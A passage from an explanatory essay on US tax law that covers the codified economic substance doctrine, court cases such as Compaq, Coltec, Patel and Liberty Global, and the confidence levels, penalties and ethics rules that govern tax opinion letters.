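Congress required a transaction to pass both parts of the test, which ended the argument over whether one was enough. For individuals, the test covers only business and income-producing activities. Congress also limited the test to transactions "to which the economic substance doctrine is relevant", and told courts to decide relevance as if it had never passed the section. This relevance language seemed minor in 2010, but by 2026 it was the main subject of dispute.

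### Compaq's hour of trading

Judges who agree on the test can still disagree about the arithmetic. In 1992 the computer maker Compaq had made a large capital gain by selling shares, and a securities firm proposed a trade to reduce the tax. On 16 September Compaq paid about $888 million for certificates for ten million shares in the oil company Royal Dutch, including the right to a dividend that was about to be paid. Within little more than an hour it sold them all back, without the dividend, for about $868 million. The Netherlands kept 15 percent of the dividend as tax, and Compaq claimed a US foreign tax credit, which reduces US tax by the amount of tax paid abroad.

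| Item | $ million |
|---|---|
| Dividend | +22.55 |
| Fall in price between purchase and resale | −19.17 |
| Commissions and other costs | −1.49 |
| Result before any tax | +1.89 |
| Dutch tax on the dividend | −3.38 |
| Result after Dutch tax | −1.49 |
| US credit for the Dutch tax | +3.38 |
| US tax on the $1.89 million profit, at 34 percent | −0.64 |
| Final result | +1.25 |

The Tax Court measured Compaq's profit after Dutch tax. Without the US credit for that tax, Compaq would have lost $1.49 million on a trade with almost no market risk. The court disallowed the credit in 1999, but the Fifth Circuit reversed in 2001. It thought the Tax Court had counted the Dutch tax as a cost while ignoring the credit that offset it. It reasoned that courts measuring pre-tax profit should leave out foreign taxes as well as American ones, and on that basis Compaq had made $1.89 million.

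The Fifth Circuit's method is more consistent, but it hides where the profit came from. The share price fell by almost exactly the value of the dividend after Dutch tax, so the price before the dividend already reflected the tax that the owner on the dividend date would bear. A shareholder who could not use the credit had a reason to sell before the dividend, and Compaq, which could use it, had a reason to buy. Compaq's "profit before tax" was the value of the credit, less costs.

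By then Congress had already dealt with this trade. From 1997 it denied the credit to anyone who held the shares for 15 days or less around the dividend date. In 2010 it added that a court may count a hoped-for profit in a taxpayer's favour only if the profit is substantial compared with the tax benefit. Federal Tax Procedure (2026), a blog on tax litigation, explains that experienced tax lawyers knew Congress wanted this clarification because taxpayers had been defending deals by pointing to remote chances of profit. Congress also told the Treasury to write regulations that treat foreign taxes as costs in appropriate cases, which is closer to the Tax Court's calculation.

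### Two taxpayers who met the text

In Compaq's case, the two sides argued about whether the trade had substance. Coltec and Summa Holdings raised a sharper problem because each court accepted that the taxpayer had satisfied the words of the statute.

Coltec Industries, an American manufacturer, had a gain of about $241 million in 1996. One of its subsidiaries, which faced claims from people harmed by asbestos, gave a nearly dormant affiliate a $375 million promissory note. The affiliate agreed to take on the asbestos liabilities and issued shares in return. Because the expected claims offset most of the note's value, the shares were worth little, and the subsidiary sold them to two banks for $500,000.

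The loss came from a basis rule. Someone who exchanges property for shares normally carries over the property's basis to the shares and subtracts any debts the company takes on. The code made an exception for liabilities that would be deductible when paid, and asbestos claims were deductible. Coltec therefore subtracted nothing and reported a loss of about $379 million on shares worth half a million. KPMG wanted a similar effect from BLIPS, in which the opinion writers left the loan premium out of the client's debt, but Coltec's liabilities were real and a statutory exception covered them.

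In 2004 a trial court ruled for Coltec, holding that using the economic substance doctrine to defeat a taxpayer who had complied with the code would violate the separation of powers. The Federal Circuit reversed in 2006. It agreed that the words of the statute gave Coltec the high basis, but it found that moving the liabilities to the affiliate had no purpose except to save tax. The subsidiary remained liable to the asbestos victims whatever the affiliate had promised. According to a 2010 article by Bret Wells, Congress wrote the doctrine into the code partly because of alarm at the trial court's view of it.

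Summa Holdings won in 2017 with a plan that also looked artificial. Congress had created a kind of company called a DISC to lower taxes on exports. An exporter pays its DISC a commission and deducts it, even if the DISC does no work. The DISC owes no income tax. The family that controlled Summa arranged for two sons' Roth retirement accounts to own the shares in its DISC. Investments in a Roth account grow tax-free, but the law allows contributions of only a few thousand dollars a year. Between 2002 and 2008, more than $5 million passed from Summa through the DISC to the accounts. The IRS treated the payments as ordinary dividends to Summa's shareholders, followed by contributions to the Roth accounts far over the limit.

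The Sixth Circuit Court of Appeals rejected the IRS's position. It reasoned that Congress had designed both the DISC and the Roth account to save tax, and that the IRS could not fault a DISC for being empty when Congress had authorised it to be empty. The judges accepted that Congress might have overlooked that taxpayers could combine the two, but thought this made no difference.

The doctrine could settle Coltec's case because the rule about losses rested on the assumption that somebody had lost something, and a judge could ask whether anyone had. A DISC involves no such assumption, so the doctrine leaves it uncertain whether permission to use each of two forms includes permission to combine them for a result that nobody in Congress foresaw.

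### The dispute over relevance

In *Patel*, the Tax Court had its first chance to say when the 2010 statute applies. Sunil Patel, an eye surgeon in Texas, owned several medical businesses and formed two small insurance companies to insure them. The businesses deducted their premiums, and the insurers could exclude up to $1.2 million a year in premiums from tax, or $2.2 million from 2016. Patel's assistant asked an adviser "what the max is that we can pay into the captive", meaning the insurance company. The businesses paid Patel's insurers just over $4.5 million in the years at issue. In those years they also kept commercial insurance against many of the same risks, for about $68,000 to $106,000 a year.

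The U.S. Tax Court had already ruled in 2024 that the arrangement was not insurance, so the deductions were disallowed and only penalties remained to be decided. All 18 participating judges agreed that the government must show that the economic substance doctrine is relevant before a court applies the two-part test. Otherwise, the court reasoned, Congress's reference to relevance would have no effect. The court found the doctrine relevant to Patel because judges in earlier cases had applied it to insurance arrangements for decades, including one in which a company insured itself through its own subsidiary. Patel lost, but Tax Controversy 360's *Tax Court confirms codified economic substance doctrine requires threshold relevancy determination* (2025) advised other taxpayers to start preparing arguments that the doctrine was not relevant to them.

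The next large case involved a purer loophole. The telecommunications group Liberty Global built a plan called Project Soy around a mismatch in the international tax rules that Congress passed in 2017. Under those rules, an American company pays tax each year on certain earnings of its foreign subsidiaries. It may also deduct dividends from those subsidiaries, though the trial judge found that Congress meant the deduction only for earnings outside the annual tax. The annual tax falls on whoever owns the subsidiary on the last day of its tax year, so an owner who sold earlier might escape it and still use that year's earnings to support the deduction.

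Liberty Global's American company, LGI, held 56.6 percent of a Belgian telecommunications business through a subsidiary and planned to sell the stake to its British parent at a gain of $2.4 billion. The tax code treats such a gain as a dividend, up to the seller's share of the Belgian company's earnings, so the Belgian company needed large earnings quickly for the whole gain to qualify. In December 2018, LGI's affiliates changed the form and financing of a company beneath the Belgian one, which produced $4.8 billion of earnings for tax purposes. The seller's share was about $2.7 billion, more than enough to cover the gain. The sale took place on 28 December, three days before the year ended. On LGI's reading, the whole gain was a deductible dividend and nobody owed the annual tax on the earnings behind it.

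LGI admitted that the steps before the sale did not meaningfully change its economic position and had no substantial purpose except tax. It sued for a refund of nearly $110 million, arguing only that the doctrine was not relevant. The trial judge answered that relevance was not a separate question. In April 2026 the Tenth Circuit ruled against LGI by two votes to one in *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States of America* (2026). The majority held that the doctrine is relevant when taxpayers "mechanically utilize" the code to obtain a benefit that Congress did not intend, and LGI had not argued that Congress intended this one.

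Judge Allison Eid dissented and proposed a narrower test. She read the older cases as interpretations of particular words. Gregory's case was about the meaning of "reorganization", Knetsch's about "indebtedness" and Coltec's about "loss", and each word describes an economic fact that a court can check. Where Congress attached a benefit to a form, or left a choice to the taxpayer, Eid would not apply the doctrine. Her closest precedent was *Cottage Savings* (1991), in which a savings bank exchanged mortgages that had fallen in value for similar ones and deducted the loss, about $2.4 million. The Supreme Court allowed the deduction, although the bank made the swap for tax purposes and ended up in much the same position. The loss was real, and the bank had chosen when to recognise it.

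Eid applied the same reasoning to Project Soy. The government conceded that LGI's gain was real, and an owner may choose when to sell. The government called the earnings artificial, yet it would have taxed them if the sale had taken place on 31 December.

That answer works well for the sale date but less well for the earlier steps. In *Cottage Savings* the bank had a $2.4 million loss and deducted it once. The Belgian earnings and the gain on the sale both reflected the value of one telecommunications business, and LGI wanted to use the earnings to cancel the gain and pay tax on neither. LGI's own admissions also make it hard to compare the earlier steps with an owner's ordinary choice of when to sell.

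Eid's complaint about surplus words is stronger against the trial judge than against the majority. The majority called the dispute over a separate relevance test a red herring, but it asked whether Congress intended the benefit, which is a different question from the two-part test. A tax credit for an unprofitable solar project can fail the two-part test and still be what Congress wanted. The weakness of the majority's approach is practical, because Congress's intention is seldom as easy to establish as it was in this case, where the taxpayer did not contest it.

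The full Tenth Circuit refused to rehear the case on 17 August 2026. In that order, *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States* (2026), Eid dissented again, now joined by two colleagues, and cited *Patel* in support. *Patel* does support her view that a threshold question is needed, but the Tax Court answered that question by looking at which kinds of deal judges had tested before, and she uses a different method. Eid also cites a 2001 decision for United Parcel Service as a case outside the doctrine, while the Tax Court cites it as a case in which judges applied the doctrine and the taxpayer passed. According to Davis Polk's *Divided 10th Circuit affirms District Court economic substance doctrine*, a law firm's note on the April ruling, that ruling gives no meaningful guidance on when the doctrine applies.

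A taxpayer's location still matters because, on this doctrine, the Tax Court follows the law of the appeals court that would hear the case next. A taxpayer in Colorado, which is in the Tenth Circuit, must expect a judge to ask what Congress intended, while elsewhere the judge may search through old cases instead. Often the difference will not affect the case. *Federal Tax Procedure* reported that in *Kadau*, a later Tax Court case, the owners of another small insurance company conceded that the doctrine was relevant to them.

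### Signs of an artificial transaction

An adviser has to act before any judge has ruled. In *Professionalism as Interpretation*, the legal ethicist Wendel (2005) argued that lawyers must give effect to the meaning of legal rules, not only their wording. He borrowed an example from a former Enron employee, in which accounting rules define a duck by its yellow feet, white covering and orange beak. Someone who paints a dog's feet yellow and its fur white, then glues on an orange plastic beak, has a duck under those rules. Wendel thought a lawyer should refuse to write an opinion letter for a transaction disguised in this way, even if it arguably complies with the formal rules.

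To judge whether a transaction is artificial, Wendel looks at how its sellers marketed it, whether it needed accommodation parties, whether its steps were choreographed, and whether anyone tried to conceal it. An accommodation party takes part for a fee and does not care about the tax consequences, often because it is not subject to US tax.

BLIPS shows every one of these signs. KPMG mass-marketed it and chose not to register it, a bank lent money that it barely put at risk, and the clients left the deal on schedule. A lawyer who had seen the whole file could have become suspicious without any theory of interpretation. *Gitlitz* shows none of these signs, because the company's insolvency was not part of a scheme that someone had sold to the shareholders.

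The signs are less reliable for genuine transactions whose only purpose is tax. Project Soy was certainly choreographed, since LGI and its advisers took it through sixteen versions and the steps took four days. But the plan was private and not mass-marketed, the buyer was LGI's own parent, and LGI set out its claim in a public lawsuit, which it still lost. Compaq won, although it bought its idea from a securities firm and carried it out in little more than an hour.

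Tax benefits that Congress intended can also look suspicious. Promoters advertise investments in housing and energy that may lose money before tax, but Congress subsidised these projects to attract private money that would otherwise have stayed away. In a 1995 case about solar equipment, which Eid quotes, judges warned that if the government treats such deals as shams, it "takes away with the executive hand what it gives with the legislative."

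The signs therefore work better as reasons to investigate than as a definition. An adviser can use them to notice false facts and empty steps, but not to determine whether Congress meant to give the benefit, which is the only issue in dispute in a case like *Summa Holdings*.

### The case for reading tax law literally

Textualists hold that judges should apply the words a legislature enacted as a competent reader would understand them, without adjusting the result to fit what legislators probably wanted. Tax law suits this approach unusually well because its provisions are detailed, Congress amends them constantly, and people rely on them when committing large sums.

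Business and taxpayer groups pressed this argument after the Tenth Circuit's ruling. National Taxpayers Union's *Liberty Global Decision Needs Full Attention of Tenth Circuit* complains that the IRS follows an "I know it when I see it" approach, which critics of the doctrine also call a smell test. In their view, a judge who dislikes a deal can call it a sham, and taxpayers cannot know this in advance. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce told the court that Congress had made relevance a limit on the doctrine and that the judges had removed it. Crowell & Moring's *Amici Rally Behind Liberty Global* summarises a paper industry group's argument that it is unfair to penalise a company that relied in good faith on an express provision, with no excuse allowed, under a standard it could not have known. A brief from the Taxpayers Protection Alliance (2026) adds a separation-of-powers argument and says the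 doctrine should not apply where the code lets taxpayers choose between options.

These complaints are serious because tax law has more than one purpose. Congress wants to raise money, but as Eid observed, it also wants to encourage some activities and make the tax simple to administer, and it trades these aims against each other. A judge who looks for the purpose of a provision may find several and pick one. If the text produces a bad result, Congress can amend it, as it did after *Gitlitz*, and its members answer to voters for the choice.

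Amending the law often takes too long to be much help. Congress restricted the dividend trade five years after Compaq used it, and the bank trusts described earlier grew more than tenfold before Congress acted. The Treasury issued a rule to close the Project Soy gap within months, but the trial judge struck it down because the department had not first invited public comment. The House committee report on the 2010 law explains that a tax system made only of strict rules cannot provide for every transaction that someone might devise. If each gap stays open until Congress finds it, the best-advised taxpayers benefit in the meantime. Noël Cunningham and James Repetti argued in *Textualism and Tax Shelters* (2004) that the spread of textualism had encouraged shelters, because advisers could defend a literal reading as respectable law.

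A textualist also has to apply the text of section 7701(o). Congress enacted a standard based on economic effects and purposes, and defined the doctrine as one under which tax benefits "are not allowable" without them. Eid accepts this and disputes only the scope of "relevant", so her dissent is more persuasive than the trial court's old argument in *Coltec* that any such doctrine is illegitimate.

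LGI can hardly complain of surprise. Before it completed Project Soy, its executives knew of public reports that the Treasury planned to close the gap, and their advisers had warned that a rule could apply retroactively to the start of 2018. Federal Tax Procedure's *Liberty Global's Tax Scam Fails in Tenth Circuit* (2026) calls the company's multiple steps farcical. The complaint is much stronger from the owners of an ordinary business who take a deduction the code gives them and learn years later that a judge thinks Congress made a mistake.

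### Katz on loopholes in law and morality

The legal philosopher Leo Katz goes further than the textualists. In *Ill-Gotten Gains* (1996), he uses the name "avoision" for clever planning that falls between legitimate avoidance and illegitimate evasion. He argues that loopholes are built into both rules and morality, so they are not simply drafting errors that more careful legislators could prevent.

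Many people think lying is worse than misleading someone with a carefully chosen true statement, even if the listener ends up with the same false belief. Many also think killing is worse than letting someone die. Each distinction lets a person reach a forbidden result by permitted means. The argument is that if form matters in morality, a taxpayer who carefully stays on the permitted side of a legal line has respected the line and has not cheated.

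Wendel cites Katz for the point that such opportunities pervade legal practice, and he agrees that wording alone cannot exclude them, because even a rule that seems clear can be manipulated if only its text counts. But he argues that lawyers and judges always read rules through shared conventions and practices, which exclude many readings the words alone would allow. For example, a painted dog meets the definition of a duck only if the reader deliberately ignores the definition's purpose.

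This partly answers Katz's argument. It explains why someone can respect the line between lying and misleading and still see that the false representations in BLIPS were lies. It also explains why a formal distinction, such as the one between selling on 28 December and selling on 31 December, may deserve respect in one rule and not in another. But the answer depends on lawyers sharing the relevant conventions, and in *Liberty Global* three experienced federal judges, working from the same precedents, could not agree on what the convention was. Katz's argument is strong wherever the code itself makes form decisive, as it does for DISCs, because a taxpayer who follows the form has then done all that the law requires.

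### Loopholes that courts uphold

Once a court with the final word holds that the tax code gives a benefit, the client is entitled to it. After *Gitlitz*, a lawyer could help other shareholders in the same position take the deduction until Congress removed it, whether or not she thought they deserved it. Wendel's view supports this, although he is a critic of aggressive lawyering. He argues that law settles contested questions so that people who disagree can act together, and that a lawyer must therefore set aside moral reasons that would otherwise weigh against following it. She may not read a statute as giving more than it does because her client would like that, or less because she thinks the client is rich enough.

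The entitlement extends only as far as the ruling. *Summa Holdings* protects a retirement account that owns a DISC, at least within the Sixth Circuit, but it is much less clear that the case protects every surprising combination of lawful forms. The Tenth Circuit majority attributed the result to Congress's express permission for DISCs to lack substance, while Eid drew from the case a general principle about following the code's directions step by step. A lawyer who relies on the case for a new plan should explain both readings to her client.

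A taxpayer can also win an issue in court without establishing a right to the tax benefit. In *Patel*, the IRS could not collect an economic substance penalty for 2013 because its agent had not obtained a supervisor's approval in the way the law requires. Patel was entitled to that procedure, but the agent's lapse did not show that his insurance arrangement was lawful that year, and the court upheld a negligence penalty for 2013. Similarly, LGI's victory over the Treasury's rule removed one obstacle to the deduction but left open whether the code allowed it.

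When the law is unsettled, the standard can lead lawyers to deny clients a benefit they are entitled to. A lawyer who refused to help Compaq in 1992 because the trade looked artificial would have denied it a credit that an appeals court later said it was due. Wendel requires the lawyer to be able to give a public, reasoned justification that is plausible to others in the profession, which is less strict than requiring the lawyer to refuse anything that seems suspicious. Compaq's lawyers could have met that requirement without hiding anything. The company had paid the Dutch tax, Congress had created the credit for foreign taxes, and in 1992 the code did not yet set a minimum holding period for the shares. The same lawyers would have struggled to write an honest letter for FLIP, because they would have had to explain why Congress would allow a deduction for $100 million that nobody had lost.

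## How confident an adviser must be before giving an opinion

In 1992, Compaq's lawyers could have written an honest letter defending the company's tax credit, but they could not have promised that a court would allow it. They would have had to say how strong the claim was. Tax advisers do this with standard phrases called confidence levels, which range from "not frivolous" for a claim that will probably fail to "will" for one that is nearly certain to succeed. Some of these levels determine whether the client or the adviser pays a penalty when a claim fails. Moving a letter up one level can therefore raise its value to the client by hundreds of thousands of dollars.

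### The ladder of confidence levels

Most of the percentages that advisers attach to these phrases are unofficial. Rothman's *Tax Opinion Practice* (2011), a guide for tax lawyers, estimates the average answer that experienced practitioners would give if forced to name figures. The other figures in the table come from *Ethical Problems for Tax Lawyers* and two articles by the tax law firm Wood LLP, *How Tax Opinions Help* and *Should You Get a Tax Opinion Before*.

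| Level | Chance of winning, per Rothman | Other practitioners' figures | Official status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not frivolous | No figure | 10–20% | Official term, no official number |
| Reasonable basis | 20–30% | 10–20%; 20–25%; about 33% | Official term, no official number |
| Realistic possibility of success | 33⅓% | Close to one-third | Official until 2007, at one in three; professional bodies still use it |
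| Substantial authority | 35–40% | About 40% | Official term, no official number |
| More likely than not | Over 50% | Over 50% | Official term and official number |
| Should | 70–75% | About 60% | Practitioners' term |
| Will | 90–95% or more | "Nearly assured" | Practitioners' term |

Treasury regulations used to define a frivolous position as a "patently improper" one. Lawyers in court may make any nonfrivolous argument. A client gains little from an opinion that his position is merely nonfrivolous, and Rothman thinks such an opinion could hurt the client by helping the IRS prove that he knew how weak his position was.

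*Tax return positions*, an article for accountants in The Tax Adviser, quotes the regulation's description of a reasonable basis as a "relatively high standard", which a "merely arguable" claim does not meet. One relevant and persuasive authority can be enough to meet the standard.

For substantial authority, the legal authorities in the client's favour must be substantial in relation to those against. Under the regulation (eCFR, *§ 1.6662-4 Substantial understatement of income tax*), authorities include statutes, court decisions, IRS rulings and the congressional committee reports that explain a law's purpose. Journal articles and opinion letters do not count, so KPMG could not have strengthened a position by collecting a second letter from Brown & Wood. A careful reading of the statute can be enough even if no court has ruled on the question, which helps a taxpayer who has found a new loophole.

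"More likely than not" is the only level that still has an official numerical definition, a greater than 50 percent chance of being right. The two levels above it, "should" and "will", developed in practice. Rothman takes "will" to mean that there is no material risk of being wrong, while "should" leaves a risk that a client ought to care about. Public companies usually rely on "will" opinions for mergers, but many rely on "should" opinions for tax-free divisions because the IRS stopped ruling in advance on two vague requirements for them in 2003. Smith, in *Tax opinion confidence levels*, notes that "should" has no direct basis in the tax code or regulations, whereas each level below it matched some official protection from penalties.

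Lawyers dislike stating their confidence as a number. Rothman says they like to think their work differs from "handicapping racehorses", and adds the more serious objection that nobody can run the same case many times to see how often it wins. Federal Tax Procedure (2019) calls the difference between 49 and 51 percent "razor thin" and doubts that anyone can measure it, although an adviser may sign a "more likely than not" letter at 51 but not at 49.

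Practitioners also disagree about cases that are nearly even. Some argue that either a claim or its opposite must be more likely than not, so an adviser can always write the letter for one side. Rothman leans towards the view that an adviser must sometimes admit she does not know. The problem is worse when the law allows three treatments and the adviser gives them chances of 40, 30 and 30 percent. She may be quite sure which is strongest, but none has more than a 50 percent chance.

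### Penalty protection

Section 6662 of the Internal Revenue Code imposes a 20 percent penalty for underpaying tax if the taxpayer was negligent or substantially understated his tax. For an individual, an understatement is generally substantial if it exceeds both $5,000 and 10 percent of the correct tax. The rate rises to 40 percent for a gross misstatement of value or basis, which now means claiming at least twice the correct amount, down from four times before 2006. The BLIPS client described earlier claimed about fifteen times his true basis.

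For an ordinary position, a taxpayer can avoid the understatement penalty if there was substantial authority for it. If there was only a reasonable basis, he can avoid the penalty by disclosing the position, usually on a form attached to his return. Both tests are objective, so if a court finds there was no substantial authority, an adviser's letter saying there was does not satisfy the test, even if the client sincerely believed it.

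The good-faith defence that made opinion letters valuable depends on the taxpayer's state of mind and requires reasonable cause for the underpayment. It covers most penalties, including the 40 percent one for misstated basis. In the 1990s, an individual who bought a shelter could also avoid the understatement penalty if substantial authority supported the claim and he reasonably believed that it would more likely than not succeed. A professional's letter could establish that belief, but only if it was based on an analysis of the facts and the law and "unambiguously" put the chance of success above 50 percent. Shelter buyers therefore wanted opinions at the "more likely than not" level. A client could lose the protection if he knew, or should have known, that the adviser he relied on lacked the necessary expertise.

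An article in Tax Notes argues that penalty protection is not the main purpose of most opinions. UNC Tax Summit's *Ethical Issues Tax Opinion Policies and Procedures* (2022), a set of slides for practitioners, lists penalty defence as one of six reasons for requesting an opinion, alongside reassurance, contract terms and "a version of insurance". The article's claim is plausible for mergers and other business deals, which the parties would want even without a tax benefit. A shelter buyer had no reason for the deal except the tax benefit, so the penalty mattered much more to his decision.

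### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a client can buy a shelter that produces a $20 million loss and saves him $4 million in tax. The fee, including the opinion letter, is $1.4 million. The chance of an audit is 60 percent, and the claim fails in 90 percent of audits. The penalty is 40 percent of the unpaid tax, or $1.6 million. These figures are invented and leave out interest.

The claim fails with a probability of 0.6 × 0.9, or 54 percent.

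| $ million | Penalty applies | Letter removes penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Fee | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| Tax and penalty if the claim fails | 5.60 | 4.00 |
| The same, multiplied by 54% | 3.02 | 2.16 |
| Expected cost of the shelter | 4.42 | 3.56 |
| Tax owed without the shelter | 4.00 | 4.00 |

The client expects to lose about $420,000 on the shelter with the penalty and to gain $440,000 without it. The letter is worth $864,000 to him, even though it puts his chance of winning in court above 50 percent and the true chance is 10 percent. A wrong opinion can therefore be valuable, as long as a court accepts that the client reasonably relied on it.

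The result also depends on the chance of an audit. If an audit were certain, the expected cost would be $5 million even with the letter, and the client would do better to pay his tax. With the penalty in place, the shelter saves him money only if the chance of an audit is below about 52 percent. The letter raises that limit to 72 percent.

Suppose instead that the audit is certain and the strength of the claim varies. With the 40 percent penalty, the client needs about a 54 percent chance of winning in court to come out ahead. Without the penalty, he needs only a 35 percent chance. In this example, the penalty deters most claims that are more likely to lose than win, and a false letter removes that deterrent.

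Real buyers often did worse than the calculation suggests. *Bad Tax Shelters* (Todres, 2014), a review of malpractice cases, lists their other costs, including interest and professional fees for correcting returns and dealing with audits. Some buyers recovered money from the sellers. About 1,100 clients of Jenkens & Gilchrist, for example, settled a class action for roughly $81.6 million. Most such disputes settled or were decided on procedural grounds, and Todres found only one reported shelter case in which a court had ruled on whether the adviser committed malpractice.

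### How the rules changed

In 1965 the American Bar Association (ABA), whose ethics opinions guide lawyers but do not bind them, allowed lawyers to advise a tax position that had a reasonable basis. By 1985 it had concluded that many lawyers took this to cover any claim they could put into words, and used it to exploit "the lottery of the tax return audit selection process". Its new opinion required a good-faith belief in the position and a realistic possibility of success if the case went to court. An ABA task force interpreted "realistic possibility" as a chance approaching one-third.

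Under the 1985 opinion, lawyers were also to advise clients on the likely result in court and the possible penalties, and not to mislead the IRS. A 1982 opinion had dealt specifically with shelter letters. According to Rose, it called for the writer to investigate the facts, relate the law to them and give an overall view of the likely outcome. KPMG's prototype letters followed that form, but they used facts the firm had drafted for its clients.

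In 1989 Congress adopted the one-in-three standard for penalties on people who prepare tax returns for pay, and in 1994 the Treasury added it to Circular 230, its rules for professionals who represent taxpayers before the IRS. An adviser could recommend a weaker position if the client disclosed it and it was "not frivolous". Congress had already made disclosure less useful to taxpayers themselves with a 1993 law that raised their standard for a disclosed position from "not frivolous" to a reasonable basis (Code of Federal Regulations, 2004).

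After the shelter scandals, the Treasury rewrote its rules for written advice in December 2004. Certain letters, which it called covered opinions, had to meet detailed requirements, and Rothman remarked that no tax lawyer should have to write more than one. If a promoter would use a covered opinion to sell a deal, the writer could issue it only after reaching a "more likely than not" conclusion on every significant tax issue. Advisers could avoid many of the requirements by stating that the client could not use the advice for protection against penalties, so they began adding this warning to all their messages, including routine emails.

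In 2007 Congress raised the standard for return preparers. A preparer now risked a penalty for any undisclosed position that failed, unless he had reasonably believed it was more likely than not to be correct. Clients still needed only substantial authority, which practitioners put at about a 40 percent chance of being correct. An undisclosed position with a 45 percent chance could therefore expose the preparer to a penalty but not the client. In the case of three possible treatments with chances of 40, 30 and 30 percent, a preparer risked a penalty whichever one he chose, unless the client disclosed it. In 2008 Congress retroactively lowered the preparer's standard to substantial authority for ordinary positions but kept "more likely than not" for shelters.

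The 2010 law that wrote the economic substance test into the tax code also created a penalty that no opinion can remove, because Congress excluded the defence of reasonable cause and good faith. A taxpayer whose transaction lacks economic substance owes a penalty of 20 percent of the underpayment if he disclosed the relevant facts and 40 percent if he did not.

This removes the letter's $864,000 value for the client in the calculation. He could halve the penalty by disclosing the deal, but disclosure may attract an audit. If it raises the chance of an audit from 60 to 70 percent, he gains nothing by disclosing, because his expected cost is again about $4.42 million.

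Rose objects that Congress made the provision too broad and left unclear when it applies, so lawyers may avoid legitimate planning too. The judges' later disagreement about relevance in *Liberty Global* supports the complaint about clarity. A penalty that allows no excuses is easier to justify for a deal like BLIPS, whose organisers knew it had no economic substance, than for a taxpayer who could not have predicted which test the court would use.

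The covered opinion rules set out a detailed checklist for advisers, who could avoid it by including a standard warning. In 2014, the Treasury replaced these rules with a general requirement of reasonableness.

### The rules in force in 2026

The 2014 requirements were still in force as of August 2026, according to the text of Circular 230 on eCFR. An adviser who gives written tax advice must make reasonable efforts to find the relevant facts and must relate the law to them. She may not rely on a client's statement that she knows or should know is incorrect or incomplete, or on another adviser who she should know has a prohibited conflict of interest. When a promoter will use her letter to sell a tax avoidance plan, the IRS judges her work with particular attention to the risk that she does not know each buyer's circumstances. These rules closely fit the failures at KPMG, where DeLap, for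 example, had warned that nobody would believe one of the statements in the draft letter.

The same rules require an adviser to evaluate a position as if the IRS will examine the return and raise the issue, so she cannot count on the audit lottery. Otherwise, as Hatfield (2011) explains in *Ethics of Tax Lawyering*, even the worst advice would have a 98 percent chance of "succeeding" if the IRS audited 2 percent of returns. A separate rule on shelter buyers' beliefs also excludes the chance of a settlement. But these rules govern how an adviser rates a position, and a client can still use the audit rate to estimate the expected cost of a position. In its memo on registering OPIS, KPMG made a similar calculation for the penalties it might face itself.

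How confident an adviser must be depends on the kind of transaction and often on whether the taxpayer discloses it. In the table, a "reportable transaction" is a type of deal that taxpayers must specially report to the IRS.

| Who and what | Not disclosed | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Taxpayer, ordinary position | Substantial authority avoids the understatement penalty | Reasonable basis avoids it |
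| Adviser or preparer, ordinary position | Substantial authority | Reasonable basis |
| Adviser or preparer, shelter or reportable transaction | More likely than not | More likely than not |
| Taxpayer, shelter | Only reasonable cause and good faith | The same |
| Taxpayer, reportable transaction for tax avoidance | 30% penalty, normally with no defence | 20% penalty, unless there was substantial authority and a reasonable belief in "more likely than not" |
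| Taxpayer, transaction without economic substance | 40% penalty, no defence | 20% penalty, no defence |

For these purposes, a shelter is any plan with tax avoidance as a significant purpose. The regulation on understatements still contains an older rule that let individuals avoid the penalty on some shelter claims if they had substantial authority for the claim and reasonably believed it was probably correct, but the statute no longer allows this.

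A preparer who takes an unreasonable position owes a penalty of $1,000 or half of his income from the return, whichever is greater. If he acted wilfully or recklessly, the figures rise to $5,000 and 75 percent. Advisers must also warn clients about likely penalties and tell them when disclosure would help. Accountants who belong to their national professional body must also follow its standards, which apply a "realistic possibility" standard where the tax authority has set none.

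Circular 230 does not cover people who only prepare tax returns. The IRS's *Drawing the Line* (2026) acknowledges that a federal appeals court held in 2014 that merely preparing returns is not practice before the agency. The preparer penalty still applies to these people. But giving advice before a deal takes place generally does not make someone a preparer, so the penalty generally does not apply to the many opinion writers who gave their advice at that stage.

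### Whether a 51 percent chance is an entitlement

The meaning of a 51 percent figure in an opinion letter depends on whether the law already has an answer. If it does, the client either is or is not entitled to the deduction, and the percentage measures his adviser's uncertainty. If the law has no answer until a court supplies one, the percentage is a forecast of what judges will do. In either case, the chance itself is not an entitlement, and at most gives the client a good reason to believe that he is entitled.

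The regulations support this distinction between what the law gives a taxpayer and the confidence levels at which the government will excuse his mistake. Under the regulations, more than one treatment of the same item can have substantial authority. Suppose a borrower deducts a payment as interest, while the lender reports the same payment as a tax-free return of his money. Both might have substantial authority and avoid penalties, but they cannot both be right.

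An adviser still has to decide whether to give an opinion when she is unsure of the law. If she writes 100 honest letters on unrelated questions, each with 51 percent confidence, about 49 clients will claim a benefit the law does not give them. If she writes none, about 51 clients will lose a benefit they are entitled to, so writing the letters produces slightly fewer errors. This reasoning fails for a mass-marketed shelter, because the buyers' claims all depend on the same legal question. All 186 BLIPS buyers relied on the same treatment of the loan premium, so one mistake about it made 186 returns wrong.

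One view is that a lawyer may support any arguable position, because people are entitled to have their arguments heard and unsettled law gets settled when someone makes a claim that might lose. *Loyalty Divided*, a 2009 article by David Moraine that Lavoie cites, argued that tax lawyers owe no special duty to the tax system. This view, like Brougham's ideal of advocacy, suits a courtroom better than an unaudited return, where nobody hears the argument. The right to argue for a benefit is also different from a right to the benefit. The history of the reasonable basis standard after 1965 suggests that lawyers who may support any arguable position will find an argument for almost anything.

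Disclosure deals with part of that problem, because a client who tells the IRS what he is claiming, and why it might be wrong, no longer relies on concealment. For a weak but serious position, this respects the entitlement standard well, since the client is openly asking for a ruling on his claim. Current law takes this approach when it accepts a disclosed position that has a reasonable basis. It sensibly does not accept every disclosed position, because the IRS could not examine every weak claim that taxpayers chose to send it. Disclosure also does not make a claim with a 25 percent chance of being correct any more likely to be correct, and the IRS may never read the form. The adviser can help such a client file the claim, but she must tell him that it will probably fail.

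The remaining view is that an adviser should support only what she sincerely believes to be the best reading of the law. This is the closest match to the entitlement standard and to a tax system based on self-assessment. It also answers Hatfield's question of why a lawyer should ever recommend a position that she thinks has a 67 percent chance of failing. In a 2010 article subtitled "This Return Might Be Correct But Probably Isn't", Bret Wells proposed a similar "more likely than not" standard for all taxpayers and advisers. A best-reading rule handles close cases better than Wells's standard. If three possible treatments have 40, 30 and 30 percent chances of being correct, none passes 50 percent, but the taxpayer still has to file and can honestly choose the strongest.

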